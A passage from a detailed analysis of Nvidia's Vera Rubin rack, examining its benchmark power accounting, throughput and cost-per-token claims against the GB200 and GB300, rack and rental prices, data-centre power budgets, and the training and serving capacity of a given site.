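| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.7 |
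| End-to-end tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| Wait for first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 2.0 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Queries per GPU | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Power per GPU | 3.15 kW | 1.25 kW | 2.5 |

The throughput must count only output tokens, because including the tens of thousands of input tokens in each request would make the totals far higher than the number of queries multiplied by the speed of each. Vera Rubin used about 2.4 joules per output token, and the GB300 used about 27.

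Neither system was a full rack of 72 GPUs, and the GB300 entry had 1.5 times as many GPUs as the Rubin entry. Dividing by power or by the number of GPUs corrects for the difference in size, but the first method gives 11x and the second gives 28x.

### How the benchmark counts power

The 11x and 28x figures differ because the footnote assigns each Rubin GPU 2.5 times as much power as each GB300 GPU. Ibarra and colleagues' figures, including overheads, are about 3.4 kW for a Rubin GPU and 2.4 kW for a GB300 GPU, a ratio of only about 1.4. The benchmark's Rubin figure is close to theirs, but its GB300 figure is about half of theirs.

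Nvidia's text calls the power figures "provisioned power", which normally means the maximum that a data centre reserves for a system, whether or not the system uses it. The footnote calls the same figures "operating power", which suggests power drawn under the test conditions. The GB300 was handling only one query per GPU and would have drawn less than its maximum, so its low figure fits "operating power" better. But 60 kW is exactly 1.25 kW for each of 48 GPUs, so it looks more like a set value than a measurement.

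How power is counted matters when planning a data centre, because an operator has to reserve enough for the busiest moments, even if a system often uses less. Nvidia sells power-management software that makes use of this gap, and says it allows up to 40% more GPUs in the same megawatt. With the power per GPU implied by Ibarra and colleagues' figures, Vera Rubin's lead on this test would be about 20x instead of 11x, so the power accounting probably doesn't exaggerate the lead Nvidia claims, and may understate it.

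### One query per GPU

The benchmark's choice of speed exaggerates Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300. Nvidia compared the two systems at a minimum end-to-end speed of 50 tokens a second per user. At that speed, the GB300 handled one query per GPU and Vera Rubin handled 32. The GB300 therefore got almost no benefit from batching, like the GB200 in CoreWeave's test.

By the footnote's power figures, Vera Rubin has about 5% less memory bandwidth per kilowatt than GB300, and about 7% less dense 4-bit compute. The whole 11x would then have to come from Vera Rubin using its hardware more fully than GB300 does. Per GPU, bandwidth rises 2.4-fold, so a factor of about 12 would have to come from larger batches, shorter delays and better software.

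The two operating points also don't match exactly. The GB300 was running at 56.2 tokens a second, about 12% above the minimum, so it could probably have served a few more users. If it had served 60 queries at Vera Rubin's 50.4 tokens a second, its throughput would have been about 12% higher, and "over 10x" would have fallen to slightly under 10x. The difference is small, but it shows that the headline figure depends on which loads Nvidia tested.

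A limit on the wait for the first token would change the comparison more. Koparkar says the lead is "at the same response speed", which is roughly true of the average rate over a whole request. But with Vera Rubin, one request in ten waited more than 4.7 seconds for its first token, twice as long as with the GB300. An operator who promised a first token within three seconds for 90% of requests would have to put fewer users on Vera Rubin, which would shrink its lead.

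Nvidia reports that GB300 racks reach roughly 215 tokens a second per user with Kimi K3 on AgentX, which also suggests that a GB300 can exceed 56 tokens a second. If the AgentX figure leaves out the wait for first tokens, that could explain much of the difference. The rest may come from differences in the recorded sessions or from how the MLPerf entry divided its GPUs between prefill and decode.

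### Whether the model fits in memory

A lack of memory on the older GB300 system doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though Kimi K3 is one of the largest models available for download. In a common 4-bit format, its weights take up about 1,490 GB. The 48 GB300 GPUs have about 13,300 GB in total, and the 32 Rubin GPUs have about 9,200 GB. With one copy of the model on each system, the GB300 would have about 250 GB left for each query and Vera Rubin less than 8 GB. Even if the GB300 entry kept six copies, one for every eight GPUs, it would have about 90 GB left for each query.

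The GB300 therefore didn't run out of room for active conversations. The model's size could still have slowed it down, because a larger model has more weights to read and more layers in which GPUs must wait for each other. This lowers the maximum speed per user, bringing it closer to the fixed target of 50 tokens a second.

Whether a model fits in memory mattered much more in the move from the H200 to the GB300 than in the move to Vera Rubin. Nvidia says a GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-GPU H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but roughly 80 times on Kimi K3. An H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 1,128 GB, which is too little for Kimi K3's weights alone. An operator has to split the model across two servers, with a much slower network between them. Kimi K3 already fits in a GB300 rack, so moving to Vera Rubin doesn't remove a similar obstacle.

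### Results on the other two models

Nvidia also entered two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It claims that Vera Rubin delivers 5 to 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt across all three models. This range comes from an AI-generated summary that Nvidia publishes with its article, so it deserves less confidence than the footnote.

The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters and would take up about 18 GB in 4-bit form, a small fraction of one GPU's memory. If Vera Rubin was still at least five times as efficient on this model, the difficulty of holding a huge model can explain only part of the Kimi K3 result.

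The same summary says that Vera Rubin gave each user 3 to 5 times the end-to-end speed of the GB300 when both systems handled the same number of queries. This is a better guide to how much faster the new system feels, because the GB300 doesn't have to operate at the edge of its range to match a chosen speed. But that gain is larger than the 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth, so shorter delays, faster prefill or newer software must have contributed.

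Nvidia says its entries use several software techniques. The software sends each request to GPUs that already hold its cache, and saves Kimi K3's fixed-size records for reuse. For DeepSeek, one combined program performs the experts' calculations and the communication between GPUs, which reduces data movement. The Qwen entry uses multi-token prediction. Blackwell can use similar techniques, so later GB300 entries may narrow the gap.

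When Nvidia published the comparison on 16 November, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result for Kimi K3, but the Vera Rubin result was provisional and awaiting peer review. MLCommons does not seem to have announced verification of the Vera Rubin result by early December.

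## The claim of one-tenth the cost per token

Nvidia attributes the lower cost to Rubin's higher throughput per megawatt. In a post about Blackwell's software, it wrote that this tenfold gain was "translating into one-tenth the cost per million tokens". That holds only if a megawatt of Rubin GPUs costs as much to own as a megawatt of GB200 GPUs, but by the most detailed public estimates, the Rubin megawatt costs about a fifth more.

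### From GPU-hours to tokens

The research firm Signal65 gives the usual formula in *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*:

cost per million tokens = cost per GPU-hour ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600) × 1,000,000

For an operator that owns its hardware, the cost per GPU-hour is the total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the hardware's price spread over its working life, plus data-centre and electricity costs. Ibarra and colleagues put it at $1.84 for a GB200 GPU, $2.36 for a GB300 GPU and $3.57 for a Rubin GPU.

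A Rubin GPU therefore costs 1.94 times as much per hour as a GB200 GPU, so it has to produce about 19 times as many tokens per hour to make each one at a tenth of the cost. Exactly meeting the power claim would take only about 16 times as many, and each token would then cost about an eighth as much as on the GB200.

The formula can also give throughput from cost. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Rubin's tokens cost $4.18 per million when each user receives 350 tokens a second. At $3.57 per GPU per hour, each GPU must produce 237 tokens a second, so a rack of 72 GPUs serves only about 49 users. The other two rows of the table come from the throughput per megawatt in the same DeepSeek R1 test.

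| Speed for each user | Tokens per second per Rubin GPU | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | about 2,700 | $0.37 |
| 300 | about 320 | $3.06 |
| 350 | 237 | $4.18 |

Even on the new rack, a token costs 11 times as much at 350 tokens a second as at 150. The GB200, with its 2025 software, produced tokens for about $3 per million at 150 tokens a second. The new rack produces them at twice that speed for the same cost.

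These figures divide the total cost, including the cost of reading the input, by the number of output tokens. Other sources divide by input and output tokens together, which gives much lower figures. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the GB200 at $0.11 per million total tokens at 100 tokens a second. Its requests have eight input tokens for every output token, so the cost per million output tokens is nine times as high, or about $1.

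### The measured saving

Ibarra and colleagues applied their cost estimates to CoreWeave's test results to calculate the savings per token. The table shows how many times cheaper Rubin's tokens were than the GB200's.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 with 2025 software | GB200 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | a little over 2x | about 1.5x |
| 150 | nearly 8x | between 1.5x and 3x |
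| 200 | 5x | 3x |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB200 can't reach this speed |

No cell in the table shows a tenfold saving. Against current software, the saving stays at about 3x up to 250 tokens a second, where the GB200's curve ends. For slower services, the saving is smaller against the GB200 than against the GB300, because a GB300 GPU costs 28% more per hour and produced only 9% more R1 tokens at 93 tokens a second.

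Rubin should do better in Nvidia's own scenario, but the saving at 100 tokens a second would have to grow more than sixfold to reach the claimed level.

The move from the H100 to the GB200 cut the cost per token much more. At 100 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis lists R1 tokens at $2.18 per million on the H100, 20 times their cost on the GB200.

The same cost estimates can turn the other inference results into savings:

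| Test | Baseline | Tokens per GPU | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference, DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.95x | 1.3x |
| MLPerf Inference, Qwen3-VL | GB300 | 3.7x | 2.4x |
| AgentX, vLLM's October result | GB200 | 7.8x | 4x |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | GB300 | 28x | 19x |

Only the Kimi K3 result exceeds tenfold, and it comes from a speed at which the GB300 was handling a single query per GPU. An operator running large batches at modest speeds can expect Rubin to cut the cost per token by a quarter to a half. For agents, the saving could be three-quarters or more.

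### How 30x per megawatt became 35x on cost

In August NVIDIA claimed up to 35 times lower cost per token than the GB300 on agent sessions, alongside its claim of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt. The cost claim is odd because a Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300 GPU, so a 35-fold saving would require about 53 times as many tokens per GPU. Under Ibarra and colleagues' estimates of power use, 30 times the throughput per megawatt amounts to 42 times as many tokens per GPU, which would make the cost per token 28 times lower.

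The saving can exceed the gain per megawatt only if a megawatt of Rubin GPUs costs less to own than a megawatt of GB300 GPUs, in this case 14% less. SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) instead estimates a higher capital cost for Vera Rubin, at $38.1 per watt compared with $37.4 for the GB300.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia counts power differently. The same article gives the chips' power limits as 1,400 watts and 2,300 watts, a ratio of 1.64, while Ibarra and colleagues' figures for whole systems imply a ratio of 1.4. With the chip ratio, 30x per megawatt becomes 49x per GPU, and the saving becomes 33x. If Nvidia also assumed that a Rubin GPU costs 1.4 times as much per hour as a GB300 GPU, the saving rises to 35x. Nvidia's post doesn't give its assumptions, so this is only a reconstruction.

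Different operating points are a less natural explanation. If each rack has a fixed cost and a fixed power allotment, the two ratios differ by the same factor at every speed, so they peak at the same speed. They could come from different speeds only if Nvidia chose a different point on each chart.

Nvidia's previous claim of this kind followed the more usual pattern, in which throughput per megawatt improves by a larger factor than cost. According to daily.dev's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, the GB300 had up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower cost.

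The GB300's own costs show how much depends on the chosen speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* covers recorded agent sessions with the model family that Nvidia used:

| Tokens per second for each user | GB300, per million tokens | B200, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| 109 | $0.10 | $0.08 |
| 147 | $0.18 | $0.16 |

These costs must include cached input, since a GPU would otherwise have to generate about 64,000 tokens a second to reach one cent. The GB300's cost rises about twentyfold between 72 and 147 tokens a second, and Nvidia made its comparison at 160 tokens a second. An operator whose users will accept half that speed can therefore get more than half of the advertised 35x by slowing down the racks it already owns.

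### What a rack costs

Nvidia publishes no price for the rack. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate, which includes $2,001,600 for memory, 435% more than in a GB300 rack. Tom's Hardware describes the total as the cost of building the rack and puts each GPU at about $50,000. A GPU price that high almost certainly includes Nvidia's profit, so $7.8 million is closer to what a buyer pays than to what Nvidia spends.

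The 72 GPUs cost $3.6 million at that price, a little under half of the total. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that GPU costs rose 57% from the previous rack. Circuit board costs rose 233%, but only to $116,730.

Memory is the part that changed most, because the rack holds more of it and each gigabyte costs more. The rack has three kinds:

- **HBM4**, the GPUs' memory. In *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Zafar reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects the price to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, about triple the earlier level. At that price, the rack's 20.7 TB would cost $1.1 million.
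- **LPDDR5X**, the CPUs' memory. Tom's Hardware calculates $408,000 per rack at $8 per gigabyte, against $136,000 for a GB200 rack, and $540,000 if the price rises to $10.
- **Flash storage**, at about $1 million or more. The GB200 rack had almost none.

The reports disagree about which of these Morgan Stanley's $2 million covers. Tom's Hardware attributes most of it to LPDDR5X and flash, while Mujtaba attributes it to HBM4 and LPDDR5X. The GPU price may already include the HBM4, so including it in the $2 million could count it twice.

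Nvidia can also mark up the memory it resells. The GB300's CPU memory is soldered to the board, but Vera Rubin's comes in plug-in modules, which Nvidia can price separately. Nishball and colleagues expected Nvidia to pay about $10 per gigabyte and thought it could reasonably charge a 60% margin. The customer would then pay $25 per gigabyte, or $1.35 million for a rack with the full 54 TB.

Hardware makes up most of the cost of a token. Spread over five years of continuous use, a $7.8 million rack costs $2.47 per GPU-hour, about 70% of Ibarra and colleagues' figure of $3.57. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one GPU and its share of the cooling costs about 27 cents an hour. A rack that saves power but costs more to buy can therefore meet a target for tokens per watt and still miss one for cost per token.

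Ibarra and colleagues may have slightly underestimated Rubin's cost. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, reports that Morgan Stanley puts the price of a GB300 rack at about $3.99 million. At that price, the Vera Rubin rack would cost almost twice as much, and after allowing for its greater power and cooling needs, its cost per GPU-hour would be nearer $4.00 than $3.57. Prices also vary by buyer. Nishball and colleagues found that smaller cloud companies can pay twice as much as the largest ones for some Nvidia switches, which can raise a cluster's capital cost by 10%.

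### The price increases planned for 2027

Rising memory prices had begun to reduce Nvidia's profit margin by late 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.9% in the quarter to 25 October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). On its November earnings call, Nvidia forecast 71–72% for the next quarter. Park (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등*, explains that Nvidia can't easily raise prices on orders already agreed, so it is absorbing the increase for now. Prices on new orders will reflect the higher costs, and Nvidia expects this to bring the margin to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

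*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in August Huang reset investors' expectations for the next year to the same 72–73%. 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%* reports that management was already counting on price increases to reach that range.

Because Nvidia's margin target is a percentage of the price, its prices have to rise by more than its costs. At a margin of 72.5%, production costs are 27.5% of the price. To hold that margin, Nvidia has to raise its price by about $3.60 for every extra dollar it spends on components.

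Nvidia didn't announce new list prices on the call. Akash Network cites a report in The Information of price increases of around 17% on GB300 and Vera Rubin systems that ship from early 2027. This is a second-hand account from a company that benefits when renting looks cheaper than buying. But a 17% increase would bring Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million for the rack to $9.1 million, which matches Bernstein's estimate.

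At a price of $9.1 million, the cost per GPU-hour would rise by about 41 cents, to roughly $4.00. Tokens would cost 11–12% more at any speed, and Rubin would need about 22 times the GB200's output per GPU to produce them at a tenth of the GB200's cost. The comparison with a new GB300 would change less, since its price is reportedly rising too. GB200 racks that operators already own would compare more favorably with Rubin.

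Nvidia doesn't seem to expect higher prices to deter buyers. On the November call, it raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

### Rental prices

Many developers rent their GPUs, and rents are far above the owner's cost. GMI Cloud advertises the GB200 at $8.00 per GPU-hour, more than four times the owner's cost of $1.84 estimated by Ibarra and colleagues. For the B200, the Blackwell chip in ordinary eight-GPU servers, the data company Silicon Data's rental index was $6.94 on 21 November 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that the chip costs its owner $1.73 an hour. On-demand prices also have to cover idle hours, support and sales, so the difference isn't all profit. The cost estimates are for the largest cloud companies, which pay the lowest prices.

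GPU rents rose early in the year. Nishball and colleagues wrote in May that one-year contracts for the H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 40% in price since October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares looking for a cluster to rent with trying to buy drugs.

By late 2026 there was no clear fall:

| GPU | August median (Akash Network) | 21 November (Silicon Data) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
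| H100 | $3.38 | $3.10 | −8% |
| B200 | $6.22 | $6.94 | +12% |
| B300 | $7.98 | $7.59 | −5% |

The two companies collect prices differently, so gaps of this size may not reflect real price differences. A large effect from Rubin would still be visible. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, a Rubin GPU produces about 2.9 times as many tokens as a GB200 GPU. If developers could rent as many Rubin GPUs as they wanted at the owner's cost of $3.57 an hour, a GB200 would be worth only about $1.23 an hour to them. Blackwell chips rent for several times that, so Rubin is either too scarce or too expensive to bring their price down to that level.

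Rubin has no broad rental market yet, and so no market price to compare with Nvidia's claim, at least partly because supply is scarce. Spheron, a smaller cloud company, wrote in November that the largest cloud companies and CoreWeave held the allocations for the second half of 2026, and that it and similar firms could only take advance orders into 2027.

Better data on rents is coming. S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for US computing on 1 December (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The prices, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, cover on-demand and interruptible use of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, but not Rubin.

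### What users pay for tokens

Average token prices fell in late November, but probably not because of Rubin. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which estimates what customers pay on average per million tokens across more than 300 models, dropped 18%, from $0.79 on 14 November to $0.65 a week later. The index weights each model by use, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models even if no developer changes a price. Data centres don't replace their hardware in a week, so a better explanation is that customers switched to cheaper models or a developer cut the price of a popular one.

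List prices are a poor guide to what users pay. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in the spring, but Nishball and colleagues estimated that they paid an average of $0.99 per million tokens. Their coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and over 90% of the input came from a cache, at $0.50 per million. Their bill therefore depended heavily on the price of cached tokens and little on the price of output tokens.

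Software can lower costs as much as new chips do, so any later fall in prices is harder to attribute to Rubin. Nishball and colleagues show that a B300 chip running DeepSeek R1 produces about 1,000 tokens a second without three common optimizations and about 14,000 with them.

### Who could keep the saving

Cheaper tokens can benefit everyone in the supply chain, and whoever controls the scarcest part can charge the most. Nishball and colleagues argued in May that AI developers were keeping most of the gain. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% that year, which would mean that its inference cost per dollar of sales fell from 62 cents to under 30 cents.

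They thought Nvidia had underpriced Vera Rubin, which offered more than twice the performance per watt of the GB300 at almost the same capital cost per watt. The 2027 price increases suggest that Nvidia will now take more of that benefit, though its forecast margin is still below the 74.9% it earned in the autumn. Some of the extra revenue will go to memory makers. Nvidia's purchase commitments grew by $111 billion in one quarter, and Park names multi-year memory contracts as a main cause.

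Cloud companies could charge much more for a Rubin GPU than for a GB200 GPU without raising a developer's cost per token. A developer who pays $8.00 an hour for a GB200 GPU would break even on a Rubin GPU at about $23 an hour for a service of up to 100 tokens a second, and at about $47 an hour for one of 200. At any rent between the owner's cost and those limits, the cloud company and the developer share the saving. Long contracts signed before Rubin arrived could leave the developer with a larger share.

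Users may see little of the claimed tenfold cost reduction in the price per token. At a 70% margin, a token that sells for $1.00 costs 30 cents to produce. If Rubin cut that cost to 3 cents and the developer kept the same profit in dollars, the price would fall by only 27%, to 73 cents. A threefold cut in cost would lower the price by 20%.

Competition could force developers to give up some of that profit, but Nishball and colleagues doubted that it would. They argued that freely downloadable models were still noticeably worse at real work, and that no leading developer had enough computing power to serve the whole market. Rubin could weaken the second reason. While GPUs are scarce, developers can charge what the work is worth to their customers. If enough new racks arrive to give several developers spare capacity, each will have a reason to undercut the others, and prices could move much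 closer to cost.

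## What a POD, 100 megawatts and a month's shipments provide

Electricity can limit an operator as much as price does, because a site can run only as many racks as its grid connection can power. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia, by emphasizing tokens per megawatt, treats electricity rather than silicon as the scarce resource. Any estimate of what a site can train or serve therefore has to start with the power each rack needs.

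### The power a rack needs

Nvidia allots 227 kW to a Vera Rubin NVL72 at its highest power setting, MaxP. This is a planning figure for cables and cooling, so a working rack may draw much less. Philpot, in *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*, gives about 230 kW at MaxP and 190 kW at Max-Q, a lower setting that Nvidia chose for the best performance per watt. He puts each GPU at about 2.3 kW at MaxP and 1.8 kW at Max-Q. The CPUs, switches and other parts of the rack therefore account for roughly 60 kW at either setting.

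The higher setting seems to have been a late addition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes an increase of 500 W per GPU, to 2,300 W, which would let Nvidia run the memory and the links between chips faster. Nvidia has since lowered the advertised speeds of both.

In its MLPerf Endpoints entry, Nvidia assigned 100.89 kW to 32 Rubin GPUs. That is 32/72 of 227 kW, so Nvidia used the rack's planning maximum and not a measurement. It assigned 60 kW to 48 GB300 GPUs, or only 90 kW per rack, although its power tests started from 125 kW for the older GB200 rack. Nvidia therefore seems to have compared Rubin at full power with the GB300 at a reduced setting, which would understate Rubin's lead per kilowatt.

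A POD's 16 NVL72 racks need about 3.0 MW at Max-Q and 3.6 MW at MaxP. Cooling and other overheads add to this. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures them as the power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.1 for Vera Rubin and 1.25 for Blackwell. At a PUE of 1.1, the 16 racks need 4.0 MW at MaxP, including these overheads.

The POD's other 24 racks draw an unknown amount of power. Nvidia says all five rack types share the same power envelope. If that envelope is 227 kW, the 40 racks need at most 9.1 MW, excluding cooling. The storage and networking racks probably need far less than the GPU racks, so the total should be well below that.

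### How Nvidia fits 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts

On its product page, Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW for each GPU with its share of everything else. Ibarra and colleagues' figures imply about 3.4 kW. The gap comes almost entirely from the power setting:

| Basis | Power per GPU, with overheads | GPUs in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| MaxP (227 kW per rack), PUE 1.1 | 3.47 kW | 28,800 |
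| Ibarra and colleagues | 3.36 kW | 29,800 |
| Max-Q (190 kW per rack), PUE 1.1 | 2.90 kW | 34,500 |
| Nvidia's product page | 2.50 kW | 40,000 |

The last row holds 39% more GPUs than the first, which matches Nvidia's claim that a system called MaxLPS allows "up to 40% more".

MaxLPS uses the power that sites reserve for peaks and otherwise leave idle. Nvidia's Boyle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a data centre with a gigawatt of reserved power probably uses only 600 MW on average. Nvidia attributes 20 MW of a 100 MW site's power to facility overhead, 10 MW to losses inside the racks, and 10 MW to waste during failures, restarts and the saving of checkpoints, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. Unused reservations inside the racks reduce the useful share further.

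Max-Q addresses this with a fixed power cap on each GPU. Nvidia says Max-Q allows up to 30% more GPUs, but the table shows a gain of only 20%. Cooling may explain the difference. Nvidia's 30% figure is for racks supplied with water at 45°C, which many sites can cool with outside air instead of chillers. Nvidia says this alone makes room for up to 10% more racks.

MaxLPS adds software that moves power around the site. Every few seconds it reads how much power the GPUs and racks are using, finds power that is reserved but unused, and raises the limits of GPUs that could use more. It sends the new limits to a management chip in each server. The software is too slow to catch spikes lasting milliseconds, so Nvidia leaves those to the electrical hardware. Each rack stores 400 joules per GPU in capacitors, enough to run a GPU at full power for about a sixth of a second.

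Nvidia tested MaxLPS with DeepSeek R1 on Vera Rubin. It cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 kW to 101 kW without reducing throughput, so 35% more racks would fit. The initial 136 kW is puzzlingly low, at only 60% of the rack's 227 kW maximum. Decode spends much of its time waiting for memory, so R1 may never have needed the maximum. On the GB200, with a different model, the reservation fell from 125 kW to 90 kW, so 39% more racks would fit. MaxLPS therefore helps the older rack at least as much and shouldn't count towards Rubin's advantage.

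The 40,000-GPU figure is still a projection. Nvidia labels the underlying case of 400 GPUs per megawatt an illustrative inference scenario and says that testing on Vera Rubin is still in progress. The software that moves the power is a developer preview. The plan also depends on the site's climate. Nvidia notes that a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year.

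### What lower power costs in performance

A GPU given less power has to run more slowly if arithmetic limits its speed. Nvidia's guides to these settings don't include the size of the slowdown, but a textbook rule gives an estimate. Faster clocks usually need higher voltage too, so a chip's power rises with roughly the cube of its clock speed. By that rule, cutting a Rubin GPU from 2.3 kW to 1.8 kW slows it by about 8%. If the voltage can't fall, the loss is closer to 22%.

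At Max-Q, a site can run 20% more GPUs, so its total output rises as long as each GPU loses less than 17% of its speed. MaxLPS allows 40% more GPUs, which raises the limit to 29%. The slowdown for decode at high speeds should be well within both limits, because arithmetic isn't the bottleneck there.

The GPUs in a training run work in step and tend to need maximum power at the same time, so there is little spare power to move around. Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less headroom than inference and that a site used mainly for training may start with fewer racks. It still recommends building the space, cooling and network for the full number of racks, and filling the empty positions as the site takes on more inference.

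In the 100 MW specifications on its product page, Nvidia lists 1.4 zettaflops (1.4 × 10^21 operations a second) for 4-bit training, which is exactly 40,000 times the 35-petaflop dense peak of one GPU. This figure multiplies the number of GPUs that fit at reduced power by the speed of one GPU at full power. If every GPU needs maximum power at once, only 28,800 fit, and the site's peak is 1.0 zettaflops.

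### Training runs by size of site

The run behind Nvidia's fourfold training claim requires about 3 × 10^26 operations, if 5% of the model's parameters are active. The table shows how long the run would take at an optimistic 30% of Rubin's dense 4-bit peak, and at the 3.3 petaflops per GPU estimated from the November MLPerf results.

| Hardware | Rubin GPUs | Power | Time at 30% of peak | Time at the MLPerf rate |
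|---|---|---|---|---|
| One POD | 1,152 | 4 MW | 287 days | 2.5 years |
| Noetra's site in Japan | 27,500 | 95 MW | 12 days | 38 days |
| 100 MW at full power | 28,800 | 100 MW | 11 days | 37 days |
| 100 MW with MaxLPS | 40,000 | 100 MW | 8 days | 26 days |
| 1,000 racks | 72,000 | 250 MW | 5 days | 15 days |

Nvidia and a company called Noetra are building Japan's national system for AI that controls robots and other machines. The planned GPUs would fill 382 NVL72 racks, about as many as 24 PODs contain.

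Only the POD is close in size to Nvidia's largest Vera Rubin test. The other rows assume that adding GPUs speeds up training in proportion. The fourth row also assumes that GPUs under MaxLPS lose no speed in training, which is unlikely, so the third row is the safer estimate for 100 MW.

A POD is therefore too small for a frontier training run, but it could train a model that exceeds the compute thresholds in AI regulation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A POD would pass that threshold in 10 days at 30% of peak, or in a month at the MLPerf rate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 operations, which would take a POD between three and ten months. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million per rack, the POD's NVL72 racks cost about $125 million.

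Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which made it the largest known run at the time. A 100 MW site at full power could repeat that run in 19 days if its chips averaged 30% of their peak speed, or in two months at the MLPerf rate. Developers have almost certainly carried out larger runs since.

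The largest companies now have many times 100 MW. According to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026), SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to have about 3 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2026. Much of that must be older hardware, since Rubin racks have been shipping only since August. If all 3 GW went to Rubin racks at full power, they would contain about 860,000 GPUs. At the MLPerf rate, those GPUs could perform 7 × 10^27 operations in a month, about 25 times as many as Nvidia's example run requires. No developer has shown that it can train one model efficiently on so many GPUs. A company of that size might instead run many experiments at once, or use most of the GPUs for inference and generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

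### How many users a POD could serve

A megawatt of Vera Rubin can serve about 320 DeepSeek R1 users at 300 tokens a second each, by Ibarra and colleagues' figures. A POD's 1,152 GPUs need 3.9 MW on the same basis, so they could serve about 1,240 users at once. The table applies the same method to other speeds and sizes. The row for 150 tokens a second uses CoreWeave's result of about 800,000 tokens a second per megawatt.

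| Tokens per second for each user | One POD | 100 MW | 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 780 | 20,000 | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1,240 | 32,000 | 78,000 |
| 150 | 21,000 | 530,000 | 1.3 million |
| 50 | at least 62,000 | at least 1.6 million | at least 3.9 million |

Halving the speed from 300 to 150 tokens a second lets the same hardware serve 17 times as many users. At 50 tokens a second, it could serve at least three times as many users as at 150. An operator could serve three groups in turn at 150 tokens a second, each for a third of the time, and every user would receive 50 on average. Larger batches would serve even more users. The waiting users' KV caches would have to be stored, but they are small with R1 and short conversations.

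These are the users the model is writing for at that moment. People also pause to read and type. If a chatbot writes for one minute in every ten of a conversation, a POD that serves 21,000 users at once can handle about 210,000 people. In a talk that Andy730 presents in Chinese in *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Buck said that service designers used to rely on these pauses, whereas an agent continues as fast as the hardware allows.

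An agent's long history also takes up memory. In Nvidia's MLPerf Endpoints entry, each Rubin GPU handled 32 requests to Kimi K3 at about 50 tokens a second. At that rate a POD could handle about 37,000 agent requests at once. This is well below the table's minimum for R1 at the same speed, as expected, because Kimi K3 is a much larger model and the agent requests contain far more text.

The numbers for leading commercial models could be several times higher or lower. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and a model that uses more would serve fewer people. Better software should raise the totals, and MaxLPS could add about a third at the same power if Nvidia's R1 test is representative.

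Nvidia wrote in March that the world used more than 10 quadrillion tokens a year. The 1,000 racks in one month's shipments would produce about 6 quadrillion output tokens a year if they ran R1 continuously at 150 tokens a second per user. This comparison overstates the racks' share of world use, because Nvidia's total probably includes input tokens, which are far cheaper to process, and many services use larger models than R1.

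### Production and shipments

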